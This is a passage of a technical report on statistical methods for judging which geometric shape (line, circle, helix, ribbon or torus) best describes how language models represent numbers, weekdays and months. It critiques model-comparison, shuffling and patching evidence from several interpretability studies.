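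With many values, leave-one-out error ranks shapes much as AIC does. For smooth codes, leaving out blocks or arcs is the stricter test. Kumar and colleagues require that a shape's cross-validated error be at most 10% above that of the best alternative. However, they estimate the probe directions, candidate periods and noise from all the problems, then refit only the weights in each fold. They acknowledge that this does not test the whole pipeline on unseen problems. If the folds divide problems at random, as their description suggests, nearly every held-out value also occurs in the training data.

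### The marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood, or evidence, averages the probability of the data over all the weights a shape could have:

Z = ∫ p(activations | weights) p(weights) d(weights)

A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives less to any particular one. The size of this penalty is easy to calculate for one function and one coordinate. Let the function have mean square 1 and be uncorrelated with the functions already in the model. Let its least-squares weight be ŵ, the noise variance σ² and the prior variance of the weight α. Adding the function changes the log evidence by

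½ · [nα/(nα + σ²)] · nŵ²/σ² − ½ ln(1 + nα/σ²)

The first term measures the improvement in fit, and the second is a penalty that doesn't depend on how useful the function is. With 100 values and α = σ², the penalty is 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm). BIC applies the same penalty, ½ ln n, on this scale. Kono and Kubokawa describe how BIC follows from approximating this integral.

The penalty depends on the prior. It doubles to 4.6 nats if α is 100 times larger and falls to 0.35 if α is 100 times smaller. A researcher can therefore favor simple or complex shapes by changing α, a setting that papers seldom discuss. Kumar and colleagues choose α by maximizing the evidence of the best shape. For their strictest grade, they also require the same shape to win at three fixed values of α, which is a sensible precaution.

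They select a shape when its log evidence exceeds that of a smooth baseline by 5 nats, a factor of about 150 in probability. Among the best-supported shapes for their main quantities, the median lead was 10,866 nats, and they acknowledge that the threshold of 5 does not affect such cases. Their model treats problems with the same value as independent, so leads of this size partly reflect the thousands of problems in each comparison and cannot be read as odds on the shape of the value means.

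Evidence also compares only the shapes on the list. VanderPlas makes this criticism of Bayesian periodograms, which give the probability of each frequency assuming the signal is a sine wave. If the signal has another shape, the result can look very certain and still be wrong.

### When a line passes for a circle

Long periods are the most common reason for mistaking one shape for another. Over the values 0 to 99, the correlation between a and sin(2πa/100) is −0.78. If the activations lie exactly on a straight line, the sine alone therefore has an R² of 0.61, and the cosine adds less than 0.001. A circle fitted to shuffled values has an average R² of 0.02, so a researcher who fitted only a circle would report a highly significant circle even though the activations lie on a line.

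The fitted equation shows what went wrong:

a ≈ 49.5 − cos(2πa/100) − 31.8·sin(2πa/100)

It places 0 at 48.5 and 99 at 50.5, although the two lie at opposite ends of the line. Both terms also point along the same direction in activation space, so the "circle" is flat. Kumar and colleagues guard against this by requiring substantial variance in a second direction before they report a circle. An open arc would still pass that check. If one coordinate follows a and another, with the same variance, follows (a − 49.5)², fitting a circle of period 100 gives an R² of 0.77. A more direct test is to measure the distance between the activations for 0 and 99, which should be neighbors on a circle.

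Including the line in the fit corrects the error for perfectly straight data, since the line then explains all the variance and the circle adds nothing. But the shares of variance still depend on the order of entry, because the line gets 100% if it is entered first and only 39% if it is entered after the circle. It is therefore sensible to report the gain in R² from adding each part last, here 0.39 for the line and 0 for the circle, and to describe the remaining 0.61 as variance that either could explain.

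The overlap also makes the fitted weights less stable. Their variance is about 2.6 times what it would be if the line and the sine were uncorrelated. The errors in the two weights tend to have the same sign and partly cancel in the prediction, so the prediction can be accurate even when the individual weights are not. Limiting the range to the values 25 to 74, where the sine falls steadily, makes the weights much less stable. The correlation there is −0.99, which raises their variance to about 70 times what it would be without correlation.

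Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted directions of their helix were mostly perpendicular, except those of the line and the period-100 sine. The overlap between these two functions could alone explain the exception, because their fitted directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.78 even if the high-dimensional activations had no relation to the number.

A curved trend causes more trouble than a straight one. Suppose one coordinate follows (a − 49.5)³, an S-shaped curve that rises throughout and has no cycle.

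| Activations | Line | Circle, period 100 | Helix, period 100 | Cubic polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S-shaped curve | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
| Circle, period 100 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

For the S-shaped curve, adding the circle to the line gives an F-statistic of about 2,100. AIC and BIC both favor the helix over the line by more than 370, and leave-one-out error also favors it. The helix does better because it bends in roughly the right places, while a line can't bend. In the fitted helix, the linear part has about twice the variance of the data, and the sine cancels much of it. The cubic polynomial, which has the same number of functions, fits the curve exactly.

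The bottom row shows why one should not simply subtract a trend before looking for a circle. If the activations form a circle with period 100, removing the best-fitting line removes 30% of their variance. A line and a circle overlap much less at period 10, where the circle makes ten turns and accounts for only 0.6% of a straight line's variance.

### Searching over periods

The rules so far assume a period chosen in advance. For a single component with shuffled values, treated as random noise, the chance that a circle with a fixed period has an R² of at least x is

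(1 − x)^((n − 3)/2)

With 100 values, an R² of 0.06 is significant at the 5% level for one circle whose period was chosen in advance. Keeping the best of 49 circles, as in the earlier example, raises the threshold to about 0.13. Choosing several periods raises the R² expected by chance further. Four periods chosen in advance explain 0.08 of a shuffled component's variance on average, while the best four of the 49 explain about 0.27.

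More coordinates reduce the effect, because a period would have to fit all of them by chance. With ten components of equal variance, the best of 49 circles averages about 0.04. Real components have unequal variances, so the practical solution is still to repeat the whole search under each shuffle, as in the shuffled-value procedure above.

If the analysis chooses a set of periods, it must choose the best set again for each shuffle. Kumar and colleagues compare the power of their periods with the maximum power over all frequencies in shuffled data. VanderPlas describes a similar method from astronomy that resamples the measurements and keeps the highest peak each time. He suggests about 10/r repetitions to estimate a false-alarm rate of r, so 1,000 for a rate of 1%. For fits with several harmonics, *Detecting non-sinusoidal periodicities in observational data using multi-harmonic periodograms*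 (Baluev, 2008) derives approximate formulas for the false-alarm rate that make repeated resampling unnecessary.

VanderPlas warns that resampling fails when the noise is correlated. Smooth codes have the same problem, since shuffling removes their smoothness. A straight line is an extreme example. The R² of a circle with j turns on linear data is

6 / [ (n² − 1) sin²(πj/n) ]

which gives 0.61, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.04 for the first four. A search on linear data will always select the longest period, and the maxima from shuffled data will confirm it as significant. A peak at the longest period therefore needs the comparison with a line and a polynomial, whatever its p-value. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they were cautious about low frequencies. They kept the period of 100 because its component was large and because people write numbers in base 10.

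Another way to account for the search is to average the evidence over candidate periods instead of taking the best. The resulting log evidence is at most ln M nats below that of the best period, where M is the number of candidates. Kumar and colleagues average over up to four periods, a reduction of at most 1.4 nats, but they choose those periods from a spectrum of the same data. Averaging over all 49 circles would lower the log evidence by up to 3.9 nats, which is small compared with their leads but not with their threshold of 5.

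Added harmonics also make the base period ambiguous. A pattern that repeats every 10 numbers fits equally well as the second harmonic of period 20 or the tenth of period 100. VanderPlas shows that in a two-term fit, every peak also appears at half its frequency. But fitting a single wave can also give the wrong period. For a star that dims twice per orbit, a single-wave fit gave half the true period, while a six-term fit gave the correct one but a much noisier periodogram. He recommends checking whether each peak has another at a half or a third of its frequency, and fitting the more complicated model only to the leading candidates.

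The set of values analyzed also affects which periods appear. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a peak at period 2 in GPT-J when they analyzed 360 numbers but not when they analyzed 361. An odd number of values does not contain a whole number of two-step cycles, so the power spreads over nearby frequencies. They call this a limitation of their Fourier analysis and use interventions as their evidence for period 2 instead.

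### Baselines and adequacy

Every comparison above is between shapes that someone thought to include. A few baselines make the list less arbitrary.

Comparing a shape with a polynomial that has as many terms as the shape has functions shows whether the shape fits better because it is periodic or just because it is flexible. Kantamneni and Tegmark do this, matching a helix of 2k + 1 functions with a polynomial of the same size. Kumar and colleagues always use a cubic as their smooth baseline. It has three functions, while the ribbon, which wins most of their comparisons, has five. The built-in penalty for extra functions does little to offset this advantage. With about 8,000 problems, nine directions and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, the penalty for two extra functions is around 80 nats, while typical leads are in the thousands. A fifth-degree polynomial would be a fairer baseline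 for the ribbon.

The top m principal components of the value means set an upper limit on the variance that a shape with m functions can capture, because the shape's fitted means vary in at most m dimensions and no other m dimensions hold more of the variance. On the bump code, for example, the period-10 helix captured only about a third of the variance that the best three functions could. The limit doesn't apply to effects on the model's output. When Kantamneni and Tegmark put fitted activations back into GPT-J, the helix outperformed the same number of principal components on addition but not on three of five other tasks.

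The saturated model fits a separate mean to each value. Comparing a shape with this baseline separates the shape's misfit from variance due to context. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that an idealized helix explains 69% of the variance of activations labeled by character count, and 73% after fine-tuning. Whether 69% is good depends on how much any function of the count could explain. If separate means for every count explained 72%, the helix would capture nearly all the variance the count determines, but if they explained 95%, it would miss more than a quarter of it.

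When prompts with the same value give different activations, a lack-of-fit test makes this comparison formal. For one coordinate with V values and N prompts, a shape with m functions gives

F = [ Σᵥ Nᵥ(x̄ᵥ − x̂ᵥ)² / (V − 1 − m) ] / [ Σᵥ Σᵢ (xᵥᵢ − x̄ᵥ)² / (N − V) ]

where Nᵥ is the number of prompts with value v, x̄ᵥ their mean activation, x̂ᵥ the shape's prediction and xᵥᵢ the activation for a single prompt. A large F means that the value means miss the shape by more than the scatter between prompts can explain. The test cannot be used on exact copies of an activation, which have no scatter. With thousands of varied prompts, it will reject almost any simple shape, because the numbers' own quirks become measurable. The share of between-value variance that the shape leaves unexplained is then more informative than the p-value.

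The best-fitting of the shapes compared can still leave most of the variance unexplained. On the bump code, the circle with period 100 fits much better than the line or the circle with period 10, but 78% of the variance lies outside it.

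## Numbers in language models: line, circle, helix or ribbon

Researchers have fitted at least four shapes to the numbers in language models. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) describes a line. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) describes a separate circle for each digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. More recently, Kumar and colleagues reported that a ribbon or a torus (a product of two circles) nearly always fits better than a helix with a single period. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the studies examine different tokens, fit in different directions and sometimes use almost the same basis functions.

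| Account | Token | Range of numbers | Direction of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the logarithm | Last digit of the number | 2 to 10 digits | Decoding |
| One circle per digit | Last token of the number | Up to 2,000 | Decoding |
| Helix with four periods | The first number in a sum | 0 to 99 | Encoding |
| Ribbon or torus | The final equals sign | Operands from 0 to 99 | Encoding, within a probe's directions |

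### A line through the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues trained ridge probes on addition problems in two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number. On test problems, the probes had a high R² at every layer, but no layer's probe placed even half of the numbers within 1% of their true value.

Both results make sense because a probe can reach a high R² here without estimating the numbers precisely. The dataset has 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone accounts for 99% of the variance of the logarithm, so a probe that only counted digits would have an R² of 0.99. Even an R² of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about 20%, and placing half of the numbers within 1% of their true values would take an R² of about 0.99999.

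A number's length is easy to track in these models because they split the number into one token per digit. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the predictions formed horizontal bands, one for each length. By layer 10, the predictions had a nearly linear relationship with the actual numbers, so the activations contain more than the length. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units did no better than the linear one, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence of a linear or nearly linear encoding. This doesn't rule out other shapes, because a linear probe also decodes the number almost perfectly from the bump code described earlier in this report, and a nonlinear probe could hardly do better.

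To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, they pushed Mistral-7B's activations along it in six consecutive layers and counted a success whenever the answer became larger. The best success rate was 73%, far above their baseline. This shows that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that the model adds by moving a set distance along a line.

Another of their experiments fits the digit account better. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at one digit with the one at the same place in 9999. Replacing the activation at the 6 gave 7212, the correct answer for 5978 + 1234. The value of the digits so far can also be decoded from the activation at a digit, such as 123 at the 3 in 1234. But the replacement changed only one digit of the operand, so the addition seems to have used the digit rather than the partial number.

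### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. If the model added numbers along a line, noise would mostly produce small errors.

They then trained a circular probe for each digit, on numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They held out 200 numbers and counted a prediction as correct only if every digit was right. From layer 3 onwards, the average accuracy was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. They repeated the analysis in other bases, where accuracy was typically no higher than 0.2. This is a good control for smooth codes, because the digits of a number in base 9 or base 11 change about as quickly as its decimal digits. A single circular probe for the whole number identified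 fewer than 1% of the numbers.

The comparison between bases shows that decimal digits are special, but it doesn't show that the ten digits lie in order around a circle. The digit code from the section on control tasks, which gives each digit its own vector perpendicular to the others, would pass the same test, even on held-out numbers.

Their intervention is more informative about the order. At layer 3, they reversed the part of the activation that lies in one digit's plane. This should move the digit halfway around its circle, turning 375 into 325, for example. They then had Llama complete "x + 0 =". The output was exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units, and it was close in about half. Moving the activation along a linear probe's direction to target a specific number worked in fewer than 1% of cases.

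If the ten digits were encoded as perpendicular vectors, the same reversal would leave the original digit with a weight of 0.6 and give the opposite digit only 0.4, so the original digit would remain the strongest. The successful flips therefore suggest that the digits have some circular order. The low rate of exact success could be due to other copies of the number, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold several.

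These digit circles have a lot in common with the helix. The circle for the last digit is the helix's period-10 circle. The circle for the tens digit is a stepped version of the period-100 circle that stays in place for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the stepped circle and the period-100 circle each account for 97% of the other's variance. The helix also has a line and components with periods 5 and 2, which are functions of the last digit too.

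### How Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark fit the helix in the encoding direction to 100 principal components of the activations at the first number in a sum. At each layer, they try every combination of one to four of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, then map the coefficients back to the full residual stream.

Their main evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces an activation while the model runs and measures the effect on its output:

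1. Run the model on a problem a + b and store the activation at a.
2. Run it on a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and record the logit of the answer to a + b. (A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token.)
3. Run the second problem again, with the activation at a′ replaced by the helix's prediction for a.
4. Record how much the logit rises.

They average the rise over 100 pairs of problems that the model answers correctly. For comparison, they also patch in the stored activation itself, its first nine principal components, a fit with the four circles but no line, and a ninth-degree polynomial in a. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

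| Task | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

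On addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the full activation, the principal components 74% and the polynomial 37%. The polynomial has as many functions as the helix, so the helix does better because of its periods, not just its flexibility. The principal components hold at least as much of the variance as the helix, so variance alone does not determine what matters for addition.

The components beat the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, the polynomial did exactly as well as the helix, so the helix's periods gave no advantage over a smooth curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J adds with the helix but may use additional structure for other tasks.

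Leaving out the line reduces performance on addition only slightly, with the circles alone scoring 6.83. The model may still use magnitude, because the circles can replace most of the line. As the previous section showed, the period-100 sine alone accounts for 61% of the variance of a straight line over these numbers. Patching therefore cannot determine whether the slow part of the helix is a line or an arc.

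In GPT-J, the distance between two activations keeps growing as their numbers get further apart, up to 99, although more slowly than the difference between the numbers. The shape is therefore not a closed circle, since 0 and 99 would be neighbours on a circle with period 100. The first principal component is close to a straight line from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, so we can infer little about three-digit numbers from this fit.

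### Which controls bear on fit and which on use

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several other controls, some to test how well the helix describes the activations and others to test whether the model uses that structure.

| Control | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on 80% of the values, patch the other 20% | The helix and the circles still beat the components | Fit to new values, and use |
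| Randomize the order of the numbers before fitting | The patched helix has no effect | Whether any nine functions would do, judged by use |
| Leave out numbers ending in 3 from a period-100 helix | They land roughly where expected | Fit |
| Patch circles, polynomial and components | The helix is best on addition | Use |
| Remove the helix's directions from the activation | Addition suffers about as much as when the whole activation goes | Use |
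| Compare the fitted directions | Mostly perpendicular, except the line and the period-100 sine | Fit |
| Repeat the Fourier analysis with 361 numbers instead of 360 | The period-2 peak vanishes | Fit |

Patching results are a better reason than the spectrum to keep the period of 2, because its peak in the spectrum is fragile. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many of the neurons involved in addition respond with that period.

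Fitting the helix to numbers in randomized order is the best control for expressivity. If any nine functions could restore the answer, a helix fitted to scrambled numbers would have restored it too. But scrambling whole numbers destroys every kind of structure, not only a helix.

Suppose GPT-J used the digit code, with ten perpendicular vectors for the last digit. The helix's periods of 10, 5 and 2 supply five of the nine functions that can distinguish last digits. A helix fitted to this code would give the correct last digit a weight of about 0.6 and every other digit at most about 0.2. Patching in the fitted helix could restore the right last digit, even though the digits form no circle. The fit would generalize to the held-out 20% of values, and a helix fitted to scrambled numbers would fail, just as in the real experiment.

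Shuffling only the last digits and refitting the helix would distinguish the digit code from digits that lie in order on a few circles. The new helix would work as well as the original on the digit code, but should work much worse if the digits lie in order. Kantamneni and Tegmark do not report this control, but their spectrum gives some indirect evidence of order. The digit code would have equally strong peaks at the periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, whereas they list only 10, 5 and 2.

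Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at the token just before the answer, where the relevant number is the sum. In GPT-J, a nine-function helix for a + b outperforms 27 principal components at some layers. The same fit is weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that Llama combines several methods of adding, perhaps because its feed-forward blocks have a different design.

### The four tests of Kumar and colleagues

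Kumar and colleagues study the same three models, but always at the final equals sign. They examine five layers and 108 quantities, such as operands, digits, carries and partial products, and analyse only problems the model answers correctly. A case is one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing. They test each case for decodability, shape, ownership and causal use.

A quantity counts as decodable if its mean activations vary along at least one direction more than they would if its values were shuffled. In the unprocessed activations, 1,445 of 1,620 cases (89%) meet this standard. Most quantities share directions with others. On average, the subspaces for 80% of pairs of quantities in addition and 90% in multiplication are closer together than random subspaces would be.

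The test for shape compares six named shapes and a cubic polynomial by marginal likelihood, using only the directions from the first test. It covers 1,457 cases, pooled over three ways of preprocessing the activations. The ribbon has the highest marginal likelihood in 1,208 cases, the torus in 230, the cubic in 13, the circle in 4, the helix with one period in 2 and the line in none.

The ownership test requires a shape's lead over the cubic to grow after the directions of related quantities are removed. This happened in 253 of 1,330 cases (19%). None of the 217 shapes for the answer digits and carries passed, compared with 25 of the 124 for the operands.

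In the test for causal use, replacing the part of the activation along all of the probe's directions with its average lowers accuracy by a mean of 12.6 percentage points. Replacing only the part along the shape's directions, of which there are at most five, lowers it by a mean of 7.7 points. These drops vary widely between layers. When GPT-J does addition, the drops for the six main quantities average 53.0 and 39.0 points, respectively, at layer 14, but less than 2 points at layer 4.

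The sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J is one of the 46 cases that pass all four tests. The ribbon fits better than the cubic by 29,580 nats, and removing the directions of the two tens digits increases the gap to 55,758 nats. Removing the ribbon's directions lowers accuracy by 35.5 points, while removing all of the probe's directions lowers it by 56.6 points.

### Codes that would also look like a ribbon

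The ribbon's dominance is less informative than it seems, because the ribbon has more functions than any other candidate. This matters most for digits, because ten values allow only nine independent functions besides the constant, and the ribbon uses five. If a code represents the digits as ten perpendicular vectors, any shape with m functions accounts for exactly m/9 of the variance between digits.

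| Shape | Functions | Share of the variance between unordered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ribbon | 5 | 0.56 |
| Torus | 4 | 0.44 |
| Helix with one period | 3 | 0.33 |
| Cubic | 3 | 0.33 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.22 |
| Line | 1 | 0.11 |

With thousands of problems, the penalty for extra functions is far too small to change this ranking. The ribbon would have the highest evidence, followed by the torus, even though the digits have no order.

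A shuffled-value test can catch such cases, because shuffling the digits of this code changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues run one, but only for their strictest evidence grade. Of the 1,330 cases that went on to the ownership test, 911 have the next grade down, which doesn't require the shuffled-value test. They also don't require it for a case to count among the 1,208 ribbons.

A shape can more easily fail to fit when a quantity has many values. For the numbers 0 to 99, a ribbon uses only five of 99 possible functions. Even so, a ribbon can fit better than a helix on a smooth curve that has no cycle. For example, a helix with period 100 accounts for about 8% of the variance in the part of a fourth-degree polynomial that a cubic cannot fit, while a ribbon with the same period accounts for about 97%. The ribbon's extra functions multiply the cosine and the sine by the value, which lets it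 fit bends that a helix with one turn cannot. If the best-fitting period is as long as the whole range, a good ribbon fit may only mean that the activations follow a smooth, bending curve.

The log evidence treats problems with the same value as independent, so when there are many problems, small misfits decide which shape it favors. With the 8,415 problems in GPT-J's addition and a prior variance equal to the noise variance, it favors the ribbon once the ribbon's two extra functions explain variation equal to about 0.2% of the variance among problems that share a value. A real helix with a barely noticeable distortion would then be classified as a ribbon.

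In the best-supported cases, the ribbon's median lead over the cubic is 10,866 nats, much larger than that. With 8,415 problems and nine directions, this means the ribbon explains extra variation equal to about 29% of the variance within values, so it is clearly a better description than the cubic. But the claim that numbers lie on a ribbon and not a helix depends on the ribbon's lead over the runner-up, for which the threshold is only 5 nats after a correction for uncertainty about the period.

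The comparison omits two important alternatives. One is the saturated model, which fits a free mean for each value. For an operand with 100 values, it would beat the ribbon once the value means deviated from the ribbon by about 5% of the variance within values. Without it, we can't tell whether the ribbon fits well or only fits better than the other six models.

The comparison leaves out the helix with several periods, which is what Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. It includes only a helix with one period, and nobody in this dispute claims that one period is enough. For the last digit, a torus with periods 10 and 5 is built from two of the circles in their helix, so when the torus beats a single circle, that supports their account if anything. Kumar and colleagues say that their shapes refine the helix and do not contradict it.

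### What ownership and ablation can decide

The ownership test looks well suited to deciding between a helix and digit circles. For an operand, the related quantities are its two digits. If removing the digits also removes the operand's shape, one might conclude that the model represents the digits and has no separate shape for the number.

But a perfect helix would fail this test too. Averaging its activations over all numbers with the same last digit cancels the period-100 circle and leaves the line and the periods 2, 5 and 10. Averaging over all numbers with the same tens digit leaves the line and the period-100 circle. Together, the two sets of averages span every direction of the helix. If the digit probes recover all of these directions, removing them deletes the whole helix, and the operand does not own its shape by this test. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can delete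 directions that belong to the quantity itself. We would therefore expect the 99 operand cases without ownership under either account.

The ablations show that the model depends on the probe's directions, but it is unclear how much of the effect is due to the shape. Ablating the shape's directions lowers accuracy by 7.7 points, which is 61% of the 12.6 points lost when all the probe's directions are ablated. The median probe has nine directions, and the shape occupies at most five, or 56% of them. The loss in accuracy need not be proportional to the number of directions ablated, and some probes have many more than nine. Still, showing that the shape accounts for more than its share would require a comparison with random subspaces drawn from within the probe's own directions.

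For each ablation, Kumar and colleagues also remove five random subspaces of equal rank, drawn from all 4,096 dimensions, and subtract the average change in the answer's logit. A random subspace with nine directions holds on average only 0.2% of an activation's variance, so removing it changes very little. The probe's directions hold much more, because the method selects directions that vary with the value. As Kumar and colleagues note, the control matches the number of directions but not the variance. Removing directions of similar variance that encode an irrelevant quantity would be a stricter comparison. The losses of 12.6 and 7.7 points are raw changes in accuracy, with no control subtracted.

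### What follows for the dispute

The line is the weakest of the four as a full description because it cannot explain why errors cluster at multiples of 10. Even when GPT-J adds only two numbers, about 74% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10. The line has better support as one component among several, and over long ranges position along it probably follows the logarithm of the number. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) finds that the logarithm explains 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances between number representations, compared with 8 to 15% for the number of digits. On that account, the representation curves overall but is straight enough locally for linear probes to work. This comparison does not test the digit circles, because it considers how many digits a number has, not which digits they are.

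The digit-circle and helix accounts still disagree, but only about details. Both include a period-10 circle and something close to a period-100 circle. Probes with periodic functions recover numbers far more precisely than earlier probes did. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports almost perfect decoding from the input embeddings of several models, though OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to test whether the order of the last digits matters and whether there is a trend that the tens digit does not explain.

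Kumar and colleagues never read the operand's token, so their ribbon does not rule out a helix there. At the equals sign, the residual stream combines information about both operands, the sum and the coming answer. An operand could therefore lie on a clean helix at its own token and on a distorted one at the end of the problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a distortion may arise because the activation has begun to turn towards the direction of the answer token. The shape may also differ at other positions. For sums of several numbers, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a geometry in which digits act as anchors and carries shift the activations continuously between them.

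The two studies can be compared most fairly on the sum a + b, which both examined at the final token. Kumar and colleagues prefer a ribbon for it in all three models, but other work at the same position supports the candidate they left out. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for every period from 1 to 150 and reliably recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Testing so many periods also provides a wrong-period control, since a smooth code would not make 10 easier to recover than 9 or 11.

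Feucht and colleagues then traced the periods to individual neurons. In the feed-forward block of layer 18, they found 28 neurons that fall into groups, each of which fires with its own period as the sum increases. The neurons in each group write to the directions they had found with the probe for the same period. Setting these 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that block lowered it only to 86%.

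This is stronger evidence for several periods than any ranking by goodness of fit, because it identifies parts of the model that produce them. It also fills a gap left by Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose results at this token were weakest for Llama. The probes' directions are only part of the mechanism, though. Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic components ten times larger than normal to steer the model to a chosen sum on questions about months, weekdays and hours. They take this as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

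One could test the ribbon directly by fitting three models to the mean activation for each sum at the equals sign: a ribbon, a helix with the periods that Feucht and colleagues found, and a separately fitted mean for each value. The helix would have more functions than the ribbon, so it would need to predict held-out sums better to justify them, and a helix with the wrong periods should do worse. Patching each fit back into the language model would show whether the ribbon's extra bend affects the answer.

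## Rings fitted to seven weekdays or twelve months

A helix fitted to the numbers 0 to 99 uses at most nine of the 99 independent functions that those values allow, so it could easily fit badly. A circle fitted to the weekdays uses two of only six. The seven mean activations span at most six dimensions after their overall mean is subtracted, and three harmonics, each with a cosine and a sine, fill all six. A fit with three harmonics is therefore saturated, meaning that it would match any seven means exactly. Short cycles are the hardest case because a shape can so easily fit well by chance and there are so few ways to shuffle the values.

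### Seven days in no order

Suppose a model gives each weekday its own vector, and all seven vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Monday is then no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. A probe can still decode a circle with an R² of 1, as it could from the digit code. The decoded points form a regular heptagon in calendar order, but they would also form one if the probe were fitted to the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday.

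An encoding fit shows that the order is missing. The seven points vary equally in all six directions, and each harmonic occupies two of them, so each harmonic accounts for exactly one third of the variance, whatever order the researcher gives the days. The first harmonic's share of the variance between the weekday means, compared with one third, is therefore more informative than the decoding R².

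| Arrangement of the seven days | Decoding R² of the circle | First harmonic | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equidistant points | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Flat ring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Equidistant points plus a ring, half the variance each | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Straight line from Monday to Sunday | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

In the bottom row, seven points on a line give the first harmonic twice its equal share, even though Monday and Sunday are at opposite ends, so a large share does not by itself establish a ring. A researcher should also check that the first harmonic varies in two directions and that Sunday is next to Monday. For twelve months, which span eleven dimensions, the equal share is 2/11, or 0.18. A larger share need not reflect anything the model computes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada,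 Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives a circle with weaker higher harmonics from how often months occur near one another in text.

Holding out one day at a time also distinguishes a flat ring from equidistant points. The held-out R² is 1 for the ring and −0.36 for the equidistant points, where the probe can only predict the mean of the other six days.

### How many orders there are

Seven days can be labelled in 5,040 ways. Rotating or reflecting a circle doesn't change how well it fits, so each cyclic order accounts for 14 of those labellings, which leaves 360 distinct orders. If the calendar order fits better than all the others, the exact p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003, the smallest this test can give for weekdays. Twelve months have 19,958,400 distinct orders, so the smallest possible p-value is much lower.

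There are only 360 orders, so trying them all is easier than drawing random shuffles. About three of 999 random shuffles will match the calendar order by chance, which raises the smallest likely p-value to about 0.004.

The 360 orders also fall into groups of three. Going around the calendar in steps of two or three days turns one of the higher harmonics into the first, so the three first-harmonic shares in a group add up to 1. At most one order per group, or 120 in total, can therefore have a share above one half. That could still be a third of all orders, so a share of 0.55 does not guarantee a small p-value.

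More contexts make the seven means more precise, which helps because noise in the means varies in all directions and pulls the first harmonic's share toward one third. They can also show whether the same arrangement recurs in different sentences. But they do not add possible orders of the seven weekdays, so the limit of 1/360 stays.

Layers don't add independent evidence either, because neighbouring layers share most of their content. A Bonferroni correction that treats 32 layers as separate tests is too strict, because it requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or 0.0016, which a test on seven weekdays can never reach. The shuffled-value procedure avoids both problems because it repeats the choice of layer for every reordering.

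Months are much better for these tests. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) predicted that word embeddings of the months would contain a circle and a second harmonic. The first four principal components matched the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. Neighbouring months were typically 31° apart in the first plane and 66° apart in the second, where perfect circles would give 30° and 60°.

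### How the circles came to light

Engels and colleagues first found the weekday and month circles in language models by using sparse autoencoders, rather than by fitting a circle. These networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, they looked through about 500 of 1,000 groups and found the days, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. They also found the day and month circles in Mistral 7B.

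This is better evidence than a probe because neither the dictionary nor the principal components depend on the order of the days. If the seven days were arranged at random, a plane chosen without the labels would show them in calendar order one time in 360. Engels and colleagues picked the components that looked most circular, but even choosing freely among the six planes formed by four components would raise the chance to at most 1.7%. For the months, the chance would still be less than one in a million.

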